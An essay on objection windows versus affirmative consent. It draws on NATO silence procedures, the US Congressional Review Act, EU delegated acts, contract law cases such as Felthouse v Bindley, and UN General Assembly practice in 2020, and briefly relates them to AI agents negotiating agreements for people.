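# Approval by Silence or by Signature: Objection Windows, Affirmative Consent and AI-Negotiated Agreements

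## How a proposal can be approved without anyone saying yes

Under approval by silence, a proposal takes effect unless someone with the right to object does so before a deadline. Military allies use it to adopt joint texts, legislatures use it to supervise powers they have delegated to an executive, and firms with long business ties sometimes start using it without writing it down. Under the opposite rule, affirmative consent, a proposal fails unless the required parties expressly approve it. Signing a contract is the everyday form. The choice between the two rules now matters outside diplomacy and commerce too, because AI agents have begun to negotiate deals for people, and giving people a limited time to veto each deal is one way to leave the final decision with them.

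Suppose a caterer emails a client a draft contract on Monday for an £800 lunch for forty people on the 20th. The covering note could be "This binds us both at noon on Friday unless you object" or "This lapses at noon on Friday unless you sign." The client can accept or refuse under either note if she replies by the deadline. But if she does nothing, perhaps because she is travelling or forgot to answer, she owes £800 under the first note, while under the second she owes nothing and has no lunch.

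A proposal's default outcome is what happens to it if nobody does anything. When silence counts as approval, the typical mistake is a missed objection, where a proposal takes effect even though the person entitled to object would have done so after reading and understanding it. When silence counts as rejection, the typical mistake is losing a deal the client would gladly have signed. The second mistake is often easier to fix, because the client can call the caterer on Monday and ask for a new draft, whereas a client committed to a lunch she never wanted needs the caterer's agreement to get out of it.

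### Five settings

A proposal that passes by default can be easy or hard to stop, depending on who may object, how many of them must, how long they have, how they learn of the proposal, and what an objection does. Three public procedures show how much these rules can vary. NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, uses a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a text among the members and the text passes unless one of them objects by a deadline. Diplomats call such an objection breaking silence. In the United States, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a period in which to cancel a rule that a federal agency has issued. In the European Union, a law can let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in details through rules called delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the Council (the body of member governments) can block. All three are objection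 windows, periods in which named parties may stop a proposal that otherwise takes effect.

In the catering contract, the person who may object is also the person who will pay. NATO governments likewise object on their own behalf to texts that will commit them. But a factory owner who must obey an American agency's rule cannot object under the Congressional Review Act, and a company that must follow a delegated act cannot object to it either, because legislators hold that right on their behalf.

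The blocking threshold is the number or share of objectors needed to stop a proposal. At NATO it is one. Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* describes how a single written objection before the deadline normally sends the draft back for further work. Congress faces a much higher bar because it must object through legislation, which both houses must pass and the President must sign unless they override his veto. If nobody takes up the resolution, it fails. Objecting therefore requires affirmative consent, even within an objection window. The European Parliament faces a similar requirement. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020), it objects by a majority of its component members, so a member who is absent helps the delegated act as much as one who votes against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority.

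The time people have to object depends on when the clock starts and which days count, as well as on the length of the window. For EU delegated acts, the Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2016) says the window should in principle last at least two months, and the Parliament and the Council can each extend its own window by two months. The clock starts only when both have received the act in every official language. The Commission also agreed not to send ordinary delegated acts between 22 December and 6 January or between 15 July and 20 August, when a window could run down while the people who might object were away. The US Congress has 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting days when either house is adjourned for more than three days. At NATO, the chair sets the deadline each time.

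Notice matters because silence means little from someone who never saw the text. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), an agency must send each house a copy of its rule, a concise statement about it and the proposed effective date. For a major rule (broadly, one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more), the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, adds a report within 15 days. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must show its drafts to national experts and send the same papers to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. NATO drafts generally follow rounds of consultation. In both the NATO and EU procedures, the people who may object have usually heard of the proposal before the objection window opens, whereas the caterer's client has had only one email.

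An objection can block a text entirely, and a disapproval by Congress goes further. The Congressional Research Service (2020), in *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, explains that the law then treats the rule as never having had any effect, even if parts of it were already in force, and that the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without a new law. At NATO, an objection usually sends the text back for negotiation. An objection can also exempt only the objector. If the caterer sends a new price list to forty regular clients and lets each refuse it for herself, one refusal leaves the other thirty-nine paying the new prices.

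Most EU delegated acts take effect only after the objection window has closed. The EU institutions reserve an urgency procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to health or safety. Under this procedure, an act applies at once, and the Commission must repeal it if the European Parliament or the Council objects. Many American rules also take effect while Congress still has time to disapprove them. The value of a late objection depends on what has already happened under the proposal, so a client gains little by objecting to a menu after forty people have eaten it.

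### The deadline and the default are separate choices

Both of the caterer's notes set the same Friday deadline. If silence counts as approval, Friday is the client's last chance to stop the contract, whereas if the contract needs her signature, it is her last chance to agree to it.

Under contract law, an offer that needs a signature has a deadline even when nobody sets one. Article 18 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 18 CISG*, denies effect to an acceptance that does not reach the offeror within the time he has fixed or, if he has fixed none, within a reasonable time. Under the 2016 model rules for international commercial contracts from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on private law, a rejection terminates the offer when it reaches the offeror. If an offer is open until Friday, a rejection on Tuesday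 therefore ends it sooner than silence would. An explicit yes can similarly shorten the wait in an objection window. A delegated act can enter into force early if the Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Two versions of an EU model clause differ almost only in what happens if nobody acts. Both give the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for a fixed number of years. In one, the power renews itself for another period of the same length unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The other has no renewal sentence, so the power runs out unless the legislators pass something new. The institutions agreed that a fixed term should in principle come with the self-renewing version. The Parliament or the Council may also revoke the power at any time, and by default it continues until one of them does.

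In an objection window, cutting the time from five days to one helps the proposer, because fewer people will manage to read the proposal and object. When approval requires a signature, the same cut makes the proposal more likely to fail. A seller who needs a signature may still set a short deadline to hurry the buyer, but he risks losing the sale.

The four procedures compare as follows.

| | NATO silence procedure | US Congressional Review Act | EU delegated act | Ordinary signature |
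|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | The text passes | The rule takes effect or stays in effect | The act enters into force | The offer lapses |
| Who may object | Any member government | Congress, together with the President | The European Parliament or the Council | The person whose signature the offer needs |
| Blocking threshold | One | Both houses and the President, or both houses over his veto | A majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council | One, and silence has the same result |
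| Time | The chair sets a deadline for each text | 60 days to introduce a resolution, not counting long adjournments | In principle at least two months, plus two on an institution's initiative | The time the offeror fixes, otherwise a reasonable time |
| Notice | The chair circulates the draft to all members | The agency sends the rule and a short statement to both houses | The Commission sends the act in every official language | The offeror sends the offer |
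| Effect of an objection | Normally returns the text for more work | Cancels the rule from the start and bars a close copy | Keeps the act from entering into force | Ends the offer |
| Source | Michel | U.S. Code | Council of the European Union | CISG-online, UNIDROIT |

### Why lawyers distrust silence

Between private parties, the law requires affirmative consent by default. The UN sales convention and the UNIDROIT principles contain the same sentence: "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance."

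The usual illustration in English law is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse, a London builder, wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. The uncle believed they had agreed on £30, and the nephew believed it was 30 guineas (£31 10s). In January 1861 the uncle wrote to propose splitting the difference at £30 15s, adding, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine." The nephew never replied, but he did mean to sell the horse to his uncle. When he auctioned his farm stock that February, he told the auctioneer, Bindley, that the horse was already sold. Bindley forgot and sold it to someone else for £33. The uncle sued Bindley for disposing of his property, and to win he had to show that he owned the horse by the day of the auction.

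The uncle won £33 at trial but lost it on review. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle "had no right to impose upon the nephew a sale" that the nephew could escape only by writing back. The nephew had intended to sell, but he had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself.

This case is slightly awkward for the rule because the nephew was silent but did consent. Lawyers have since suggested that his instruction to the auctioneer was an acceptance by conduct. Mr Justice Keating, who agreed with the result, thought there would probably have been some difficulty had the dispute been between uncle and nephew. The principle survived these doubts because it concerns who chooses the procedure, and the uncle had chosen the default and everything else about the window on his own. Schlechtriem (1998) draws the same line for the sales convention in *English Commentary on the UN Convention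 on the International Sale of Goods*. Silence can express an intention to accept, but an offeror cannot bind the other side by writing a silence clause into his offer.

Silence is also hard to interpret as evidence of assent. Williston points out in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* that an offer may go unanswered for various reasons, and that silence stays ambiguous even when the offeror has announced that he will take it for assent. American law still lets silence count as acceptance in some situations. The Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) summarises three from the Restatement, an influential digest of American contract law. In one, the offer invites acceptance by silence and the silent person intends to accept, which is close to what the Felthouse nephew did. In another, a person takes services knowing that the provider expects payment. In the third, previous dealings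 make it reasonable to expect anyone who means to refuse to say so.

Previous dealings matter outside the United States too. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, lists a long-standing business relationship, an established practice between the parties and a trade usage among the reasons someone may have to reject an offer or be bound by it. *Acceptance of an Offer* (Butler and Mueller, 2016) notes that the sales convention's acceptance rules are non-mandatory, so a buyer and seller may agree on different ones. Courts sometimes infer a duty to speak from the circumstances. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, reproduced by Chicago-Kent College of Law, an American court held a seller of meal to an order it had neither accepted nor refused. The seller's salesman had a chance every week to tell the customer no, and the seller could have written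 on any day.

The caterer's objection note therefore binds the client only if she has accepted this arrangement beforehand, for example in a yearly contract covering all her lunches. The public procedures also rest on prior agreement. Congress enacted its own review period, and the EU's legislators write the objection clause into the laws that delegate power to the Commission. NATO's members developed their practice by custom because, as Michel notes, their treaty does not set out a general voting procedure.

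Prior agreement that silence will let a proposal through doesn't settle whether the silent parties have endorsed it. Under the Congressional Review Act, no court or agency may infer any intent from Congress's failure to disapprove a rule. NATO (2023), by contrast, describes every decision it announces as the expression of the collective will of all its members, and that includes decisions that passed because no member wrote to object.

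## Silence procedures that one objector can stop

Most of the argument over a NATO text takes place before the silence procedure begins. The Secretary General, the International Staff (the alliance's civilian officials) or any member government can propose a text. Diplomats then look for objections and possible compromises in committees, in talks between the national missions at headquarters, and in the capitals. According to Michel (2024), most of NATO's decision-making happens at this stage, before a question reaches the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis 2003) describes a working group of colonels that spent eight months in the 1990s on a plan for sending peacekeeping forces to Bosnia. The Military Committee approved their draft, and the representatives of all 19 members then refined its wording in the Council.

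Ambassadors often cannot state their government's position by the end of a meeting because they need instructions from home. In that case the chair (the Secretary General in the Council, a committee's own chair elsewhere) can put the draft under silence, and a government that objects writes to the International Staff. After an objection, the draft normally returns to the committee that handled it. The Secretary General can try to persuade the objector but cannot overrule it. Michel adds that officials who appear to disregard one member's objection tend to provoke objections from others, who worry about their own rights next time.

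NATO members do not vote on these texts, so they have no formal way to abstain. By tradition, NATO does not announce who objected, although governments sometimes leak the name, and sometimes the objector itself leaks it. In late 2001 one member blocked a proposal for military planners to draw up options for supporting humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Michel, writing five years later, says only that it was not the United States.

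### What a silent government avoids

Gallis separates consensus, which NATO seeks, from unanimity, which would require every member to vote in favour. Voting leaves a much fuller record than silence, and a government's parliament, newspapers and voters can hold it to that record. A silent government may approve of the text, or it may acquiesce, disliking the text but choosing not to block it. NATO's procedure treats approval and acquiescence the same way.

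Greece in 1999 is the best-known case of acquiescence. NATO was deciding whether to bomb the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo, and polls showed that about 95 percent of the Greek public opposed intervention. Other members knew that the Greek government was uncomfortable, but Greece did not break silence on the Council's key decisions to authorise force. It also did not take part in the combat missions. NATO's rules allowed this because a member that lets an operation go ahead is not strictly obliged to join it.

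Michel argues that a show of hands would probably have ended differently. The Greek government likely could not have resisted pressure at home to vote no, and a Greek no might have made it easier for one or two other reluctant governments to follow. Nobody can check this because no vote took place, and Michel defends the procedure and counts the outcome in its favour. The allies had sought United Nations backing but gave up when Russia signalled a veto. According to Gallis, they concluded that the consent of 19 governments by itself gave the war a measure of legitimacy. If Michel is right, at least one of those governments consented only because it did not have to do so aloud, which weakens the idea that the Council's decision expressed a collective will.

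The Council spared governments from exposure in other ways during the campaign. It often kept questions away from its committees, which made discussions more private and allowed decisions within 48 hours. Javier Solana, then Secretary General, used a "summary of discussions" to reconcile members without drawing attention to any one of them. The Council also gave him authority to start, suspend or end the first phase of air strikes. Its members had divided the campaign into three phases of rising severity and consented to each, so a reluctant government did not have to accept or refuse individual targets.

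Dial (2022), in *To Protect the Pledge*, calls this a way of saving face. He adds that because nobody casts a public vote, a powerful member can offer a reluctant one something in return for its silence, and both can plausibly deny the trade. Dial gives no example of such a trade, but a government may stay silent because it has received a concession elsewhere, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

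### Three objectors in 2003

Four years after Kosovo, several members did object. In late January 2003, with a war in Iraq approaching, the American ambassador suggested that NATO's military authorities start planning the defence of Türkiye against a possible Iraqi attack. Belgium, France, Germany and at first Luxembourg resisted. They thought the planning was premature and feared it would signal that NATO accepted the case for war while the UN Security Council was still debating it.

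Türkiye formally asked for consultations on 10 February. When its ambassador requested the plans, Belgium, France and Germany refused. Lord Robertson, the Secretary General, circulated a decision sheet, and the three governments broke silence. This is Michel's order of events. Gallis puts the written objections before Türkiye's request, but both agree on who objected and what followed. The dispute was public by then and lasted several more days. Germany was willing to grant a request from Türkiye itself and dropped its opposition. Belgium, which Gallis describes as "now isolated", then did the same.

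France maintained its objection, so the other members moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had held no seat since it left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. That committee agreed on 16 February to have the plans prepared, and on 19 February it authorised the help, including surveillance aircraft and Patriot missiles.

France's determined objection failed to stop the plan, although one objection was enough to block it in either body. France had a veto only in the Council, and its allies found another committee with the power to act. Belgium sat on that committee and could have stopped the plan there alone, but it had objected alongside two larger countries and gave way when it would have had to continue without Germany. Gallis similarly concludes that silence procedures work better when a single government would have to send the letter of objection,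 because that government may hold back to avoid isolation.

NATO can no longer use the Defence Planning Committee to get around a French objection. France rejoined the military structures in 2009, and NATO dissolved the committee a year later. The Nuclear Planning Group still meets without France, but it deals with nuclear policy. A lone objector today would therefore be harder to bypass than France was, unless the other members acted outside NATO.

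Some American senators wanted to abolish the consensus rule after the dispute, but the Senate settled for a non-binding recommendation that the President raise the subject in the North Atlantic Council. More recently, the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*, by three former American and British officials, proposed majority voting. In their scenario, Russia sends several hundred soldiers without insignia into a member country and seizes a city, and one leader with close ties to Moscow refuses to invoke Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause. The scenario is conjectural, as they acknowledge, and NATO did invoke Article 5 within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their stronger evidence is that Türkiye and Hungary tried to extract benefits before letting Finland and Sweden join, but the treaty requires unanimous agreement to admit a member, so we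 learn little from this about silence procedures.

Michel thinks majority voting has no realistic prospect, because changing the consensus rule would itself take consensus and no member will give up a protection it values. He has suggested a smaller change, in which the Council would still approve each operation by consensus but a committee of the members contributing forces would then run it. One government could still stop an operation from starting, but a member outside the committee could not reopen the mandate later without support from, for example, a third of the contributors.

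### The UN General Assembly in 2020

Unlike NATO, the United Nations provides a list of texts that passed by silence. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, normally adopts resolutions by majority vote or by consensus in its hall. In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic stopped it from meeting. The Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) allowed its President, after consulting the steering committee, to put drafts through a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. The window gave ambassadors time to consult their capitals. The Assembly extended this temporary rule three times, finally to the end of August.

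The Assembly adopted this rule by silence too. Its President, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande of Nigeria, sent out the proposal on 24 March with a deadline of noon on 27 March. His letter in UN General Assembly (2020) shows that nobody objected and that the rule took effect at 12:01. This looks a little like the uncle's letter in Felthouse, since the states had not yet agreed that silence would bind them. But the states were members of a common body and had their own diplomats following its business.

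The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that passed by silence procedure between March and August. Many were routine. Twenty-one of the resolutions passed on 30 June, all from the committee that handles the UN's budget. Other texts postponed meetings or filled committee seats.

At least five drafts met an objection. The Associated Press' *UN rejects 2 COVID-19 resolutions from Russia, Saudi Arabia* names the objectors to the three April drafts, citing diplomats. Muhammad-Bande (2020) announced the objection of 19 June without naming anyone. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, describes the last case in its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*.

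| Date of objection | Draft | Reported objectors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Russian declaration of solidarity over the pandemic, which criticised trade wars and unilateral sanctions | The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine | Russia revised the draft |
| 22 April | The revised Russian declaration | The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea | The draft failed |
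| 22 April | Saudi draft on the pandemic, which welcomed a statement by the G20 group of large economies | Syria and Iran | The draft failed |
| 19 June | A rule for voting without a meeting | No official names | The Assembly adopted a similar rule by vote in November |
| 24 June | Declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary | The United Kingdom, for itself and five other countries | Compromise wording passed |

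Seventy-one texts passed and five met an objection, a rate of about one in fifteen. That rate is a minimum, because other objections may be harder to trace. It also depends heavily on what the President circulated. Without the 21 budget resolutions from 30 June, it rises to one in eleven. Members circulated resolutions about the pandemic five times in March and April, and three of those attempts ended in an objection. Two bodies whose members are equally willing to object could therefore report very different rates, near zero if one used the procedure only for budgets and over half if the other used it for foreign policy disputes.

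The Saudi draft also shows that support matters little when one objection can block a proposal. It had 36 sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's *United response against global health threats* (2020), but two objectors stopped it. Under the Assembly's usual rules, its sponsors could have asked for a vote.

States acquiesced as visibly in New York as they had in Brussels. On 20 April a resolution sponsored by Mexico passed without objection. It acknowledged the "crucial leading role" of the World Health Organization, whose American funding President Trump had suspended earlier that month. The United States could have stopped it with a single letter and did not. One member state attached a written explanation of its position to that resolution, and states attached similar notes to several others. Such a note lets a government record its doubts without stopping the text, which is closer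 to an abstention than anything NATO's procedure offers.

### One objection or a majority

The draft that failed on 19 June would have let the Assembly vote remotely, which would have ended its dependence on unanimous silence. A single objection was enough to stop it. In May, members had used the same procedure to adopt a rule for holding elections without a full meeting, so they did not oppose every form of voting at a distance.

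By November the Assembly was meeting in person again, and it adopted a remote voting rule by 123 votes to 19, with 29 abstentions, according to UN Press's *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*. The rule applies only when the Assembly cannot meet for a prolonged period. It keeps the 72-hour silence procedure as a first step, and a text goes to a vote if a state breaks silence or asks for one. An objection defeated a text under the 2020 procedure, but under the new rule the sponsors can still win with a majority.

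Delegates disagreed about whether the old silence procedure had worked. India's representative said that it gave all states equal power, that breaking silence was not a veto, and that more than 30 resolutions had passed under it. Iran, in the UN General Assembly's *26th plenary meeting* (2020), also praised it as an instrument based on consensus. Liechtenstein, which led the sponsors of the new rule, wanted the Assembly to be able to speak on political questions in a crisis. Its ambassador gave the example of a broad resolution on the pandemic that had taken several weeks to negotiate.

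India was formally right, since the sponsors of a defeated draft could revise it and try again, as Russia did. But the Russian revision met a second objection, and sponsors could not call an ordinary vote between March and August, so an objection worked as a veto during those months. India's figure of more than 30 resolutions is also less impressive than it looks, because many of them were budgets.

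Other organisations limit the risk by choosing which texts go through silence. The Council of the European Union's 2006 rules allow it for a short list of matters, including replies to parliamentary questions, certain appointments, and messages on the network that foreign ministries use to coordinate policy. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, gives each member two chances to object. Under its 2006 rules, the chair must propose the silence procedure during a meeting and state exactly when the silence will expire. Any representative present can refuse the procedure itself. If nobody does, states have until the deadline to object to the text or propose an amendment in writing, and either one breaks the silence. The chair must tell members in writing whether the decision passed, and states may attach interpretative statements and formal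 reservations to the published text.

The first of the OSCE's two chances to object addresses the complaint against Felthouse's uncle fairly well. A state that distrusts the silence procedure can insist on an ordinary decision before its silence has any effect, without opposing the proposal.

### How much consent a silent government gives

Missed objections should be uncommon at NATO because members have support that the nephew who received his uncle's letter lacked. Each member keeps a mission at headquarters, and its officials have usually discussed the draft before the deadline starts. The ambassador asks the capital for instructions, and the capital can answer with a letter. NATO also says members consult so regularly that they often know each other's positions in advance.

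The protection is weaker when the Council skips its committees, as it often did over Kosovo, or when small delegations have to follow many texts at once. In the debate on remote voting, Cuba's representative argued that simultaneous decisions on several drafts would be harder for smaller missions. The problem is worse under a silence procedure, because a mission that runs out of time lets the text through, whereas in a vote it would only fail to support it. Delegations could have missed objections to the 21 budget resolutions of 30 June, but a committee open to every member had already recommended them, so even a delegation that read none of the final texts could have known roughly what was in them.

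A government that understands a text can still feel pressure to let it pass. According to Michel, a member with reservations will customarily not break silence when there is overwhelming support in the Council for going ahead. Gallis similarly writes that if the other allies are set on a course, a government can avoid stating its opposition by not sending the letter. Because such a government has read and understood the proposal and made a decision, its silence is evidence that it would rather let the text through than oppose it alone, but poor evidence that it thinks the text is a good idea.

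The dispute over the UN's anniversary declaration is the clearest example of the criticism and pressure that objecting states can face. The United Kingdom and five other states objected to a single phrase, "shared vision for a common future", because, as UNA-UK heard from several sources, it resembled language that the Chinese Communist Party uses for its foreign policy. UNA-UK replied that the phrase had been common in UN documents for decades. It complained that the United Kingdom, which often criticises other states as "spoilers" for quibbling over wording, now stood with five others against 187 of the UN's 193 members. The Wire reported that Indian officials were also anxious to explain that India had opposed the phrase in other forums and had not simply joined a Western group against China. The Assembly's President settled the dispute within days by proposing a compromise.

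One objection is enough to stop a proposal at both NATO and the UN, but the objectors whose names became public nearly always acted with others. Three governments broke silence over Türkiye in 2003, Syria and Iran opposed the Saudi draft together, and the United Kingdom wrote on behalf of six countries. Governments may fear isolation and wait to object until they have found a partner. The pattern could also arise because a text bad enough for one government to block is likely to offend its friends as well. The member that blocked the Afghan relief proposal in 2001 did so alone, and Michel does not name it.

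Michel counts thousands of NATO decisions a year, but NATO does not report how many went through a silence procedure or how many drew a letter of objection, so the objection rate is unknown. The disputes outsiders can study are mostly leaked ones, which are likely to be more bitter than average. Even a published rate would leave out drafts that diplomats had softened in committee to avoid objections.

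## Congressional disapproval of rules and agreements in the United States

Every successful objection under the Congressional Review Act is a law with a date and recorded votes, so anyone can count them, whereas NATO keeps its members' letters of objection private. There were 43 such laws by late November 2026, and all but two came within a year of a new president taking over from the other party.

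### One rule from publication to disapproval

On 30 December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, published a rule about overdrafts at very large banks. The rule let a bank either charge a small overdraft fee that only recovered its costs and losses, or charge more and give overdrawn customers the protections that other borrowers have. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president three weeks later, and the rule was void by the middle of May.

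The periods for congressional action under the Act begin once an agency has sent its rule to both houses and, in most cases, published it. Besides the 60 days for introducing a resolution, the Act sets two periods for the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service explained in February 2026. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can petition to take the resolution from a committee that has not acted on it. For 60 days of Senate session, a simple majority can call up the resolution and bring it to a final vote.

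The Act is useful to objectors because it lets a resolution pass the Senate by a simple majority. Ordinarily, a minority of senators can keep a bill from a vote by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The Act's fast-track procedure limits debate to ten hours and bars amendments. The resolution against the overdraft rule passed the Senate by 52 to 48 on 27 March 2025, eight votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The House, where a majority can already force a vote, passed it by 217 to 211 on 9 April, and Trump signed it on 9 May.

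That Senate margin was typical. Of the first 36 disapprovals to become law, up to June 2025, 35 passed the Senate with fewer than 60 votes. The exception, which cancelled a tax-reporting rule for brokers of digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, received 70 votes.

The Act prescribes the wording of the resolution, so Congress must accept or reject the whole rule. It could not have kept the overdraft rule but raised the permitted fee, whereas a NATO member that breaks silence can at least reopen the text. Nobody yet knows how similar a later rule can be to a disapproved one before the Act bans it. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, an article in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Richard Revesz and colleagues, notes that one federal appeals court has read the ban narrowly. On a broad reading, a single vote could permanently bar an agency from regulating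 a whole subject.

### A second window for late rules

The Act restarts the periods for rules sent to Congress late in a session, so that an administration cannot use the timing to escape objections. If a rule arrives when either house has fewer than 60 of its own working days left in the session, Congress treats it as arriving on the 15th working day of the next session. The overdraft rule came out four days before the old Congress ended, so the new Congress had the full periods in which to reject it.

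Sixty working days can take months to accumulate. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 lookback period for late rules opened on 19 August, four and a half months before the session ended on 3 January 2026. It also estimates that members could introduce resolutions against those rules until late March 2026 and use the Senate fast track until late May. A simple majority could therefore vote down a rule nine months after it reached Congress in August. These dates are unofficial, because only the parliamentarians, who advise each house on its procedure, can settle them.

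### How often Congress objects

*Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, from the online encyclopedia of American politics Ballotpedia, lists 42 disapprovals as of 11 December 2025. Federal agencies have issued very roughly 109,000 rules since the Act passed, so the objection rate is about one in 2,600, or 0.04 percent. Ballotpedia also lists 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed. Including these, both houses of Congress objected to 59 actions, or about one in 1,850.

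Published totals differ mostly because they stop at different dates. Trump signed 14 disapprovals in the first four months of his first term and 16 over the whole term, and both numbers are cited. The Center for Progressive Reform counted another 16 by 20 June 2025 and expected no more that year (*CRA by the Numbers 2025*, 2025), but six followed in December. Trump signed the 43rd disapproval overall on 27 April 2026, and no other had become law by late November. But the Senate's agenda for 2 December included a resolution against a decision on California's pollution standards for ships in port, according to Newsroom America, which relays notices from the Library of Congress.

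The rate also depends on what counts as a rule. Ten of the 42 disapprovals struck down documents, such as land-use plans, that the responsible agency had never submitted to Congress as rules. Leaving them out lowers the rate to about one in 3,400. Many of the 109,000 rules are as routine as the UN's budget resolutions, since an agency must issue a rule even to change the opening hours of a drawbridge.

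A more telling denominator is the number of important rules that a hostile Congress could easily have cancelled. Revesz and his colleagues count more than 100 major rules from the Biden administration's last lookback period, excluding those issued under court-approved deadlines. Congress disapproved two, so at least 98 percent survived even under the conditions most favourable to objectors.

Many of the rules that Republicans most disliked fell outside the lookback period, which opened on 16 August 2024, because the Biden administration had already finished its highest priorities, including its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. Once the period opened, the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs weighed the risk of disapproval before letting a rule go forward. Of the 13 ordinary disapprovals in 2025, only two concerned rules that had passed through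 this review and had no court deadline. Five concerned rules that courts had ordered agencies to finish by a late date. The remaining six concerned rules that had not gone through the review, two from the lending bureau and one each from the bank regulator, the tax service, the Energy Department and the offshore energy bureau.

Revesz ran that office until January 2025, so he is assessing his own work, and the count of 100 seems to concern the rules it reviewed. But prominent Republicans also acknowledged that few consequential rules were available to cancel, which gives his account some support. A low objection rate can therefore mean that proposers have learned when to submit.

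The groups that sued to force agencies to write particular rules ended up worse off than if they had waited. The agencies met the court deadlines by issuing the rules in the months when Congress could most easily cancel them, and the ban on similar rules now limits what the agencies can issue as replacements.

Most attempts to object never reach the President. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center counted 67 resolutions introduced in 2017, the most in any year up to 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Tracking the repeal of Biden regulations through the Congressional Review Act* (2025) reported nearly 75 by late May 2025, of which 11 had become law. Members often introduce a resolution in each house against the same rule, so the resolutions probably targeted fewer rules than these counts suggest, but most had still not become law even though Republicans controlled Congress.

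### The president whose agency wrote the rule

A disapproval is a law, so it goes to the President for signature. Before the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983, many statutes let Congress cancel executive actions without him. If the President's own administration wrote the rule, he is being asked to cancel its work. Whether presidents signed or vetoed the resolutions that passed both houses by the end of 2025 depended almost entirely on whether the rule came from a previous administration or their own.

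| President | Signed, against an earlier administration's action | Signed, against an action from his own term | Vetoed, all against actions from his own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, 2017–2021 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 1 | 17 |

Presidents signed all 41 resolutions against actions from their predecessors' terms, but only one of the 18 against actions from their own. That exception, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on arbitration that Trump cancelled in 2017, is doubtful because an Obama appointee still ran the bureau when it issued the rule that July.

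Congress has not overridden any of the 17 vetoes. The closest attempt by share of the vote came in June 2020, after Trump vetoed a resolution about debt relief for defrauded students. The House voted 238 to 173 to override the veto. That was 58 percent, short of the required two-thirds.

The American Action Forum (2025), a centre-right research group that tracks these resolutions, attributes the pattern to two obstacles. A president is unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's rule, and the other party must usually control Congress for the resolution to get that far. Both obstacles disappear when a new president succeeds one from the other party and has majorities in both houses. This has happened five times since the Act passed. Congress used the Act once in 2001, not at all in 2009, 14 times in early 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. Opportunity alone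 is not enough, since Democrats could have cancelled George W. Bush's last rules in 2009 and did not.

The number of votes needed to block a rule therefore depends on when the agency issues it, even if the people it covers object just as strongly. If an agency issues a rule in a president's first year, objectors need two-thirds of each house to override his veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. If it issues the same rule in his last autumn in office and the other party then wins the presidency and both houses, bare majorities are enough.

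Objectors sometimes pass a resolution that they know will not take effect. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) describes how Republicans got several past the Senate under Biden with help from moderate Democrats and others facing difficult elections. Biden vetoed 11. Such a resolution leaves the rule in force, but it makes members vote and the President defend the rule in public. NATO's procedure avoids that kind of exposure. Democrats have tried to use such resolutions against Trump's rules, but by February 2026 they had passed none. In May, senators proposed nine more, to stop the lending bureau from withdrawing consumer protections.

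### Rules that agencies never submitted

The 60 days begin when an agency submits a rule, and agencies normally decide for themselves which of their actions are rules. An action that an agency never submits therefore has no deadline for disapproval. Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act during the Trump administrations* records the first use of this gap. In 2013 the lending bureau issued a bulletin on car loans as guidance about existing law, without going through the usual rule-making procedure. In 2017, at a senator's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that the bulletin counted as a rule. Trump signed the disapproval in May 2018, five years after the bureau issued the bulletin.

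Nine of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 went further. Three cancelled Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government's. Under Biden, the EPA had treated these waivers as answers to one state's request and had not submitted them to Congress, and the GAO had agreed in 2023 that such a waiver was not a rule. In February 2025, under Trump, the EPA submitted all three so that Congress could cancel them.

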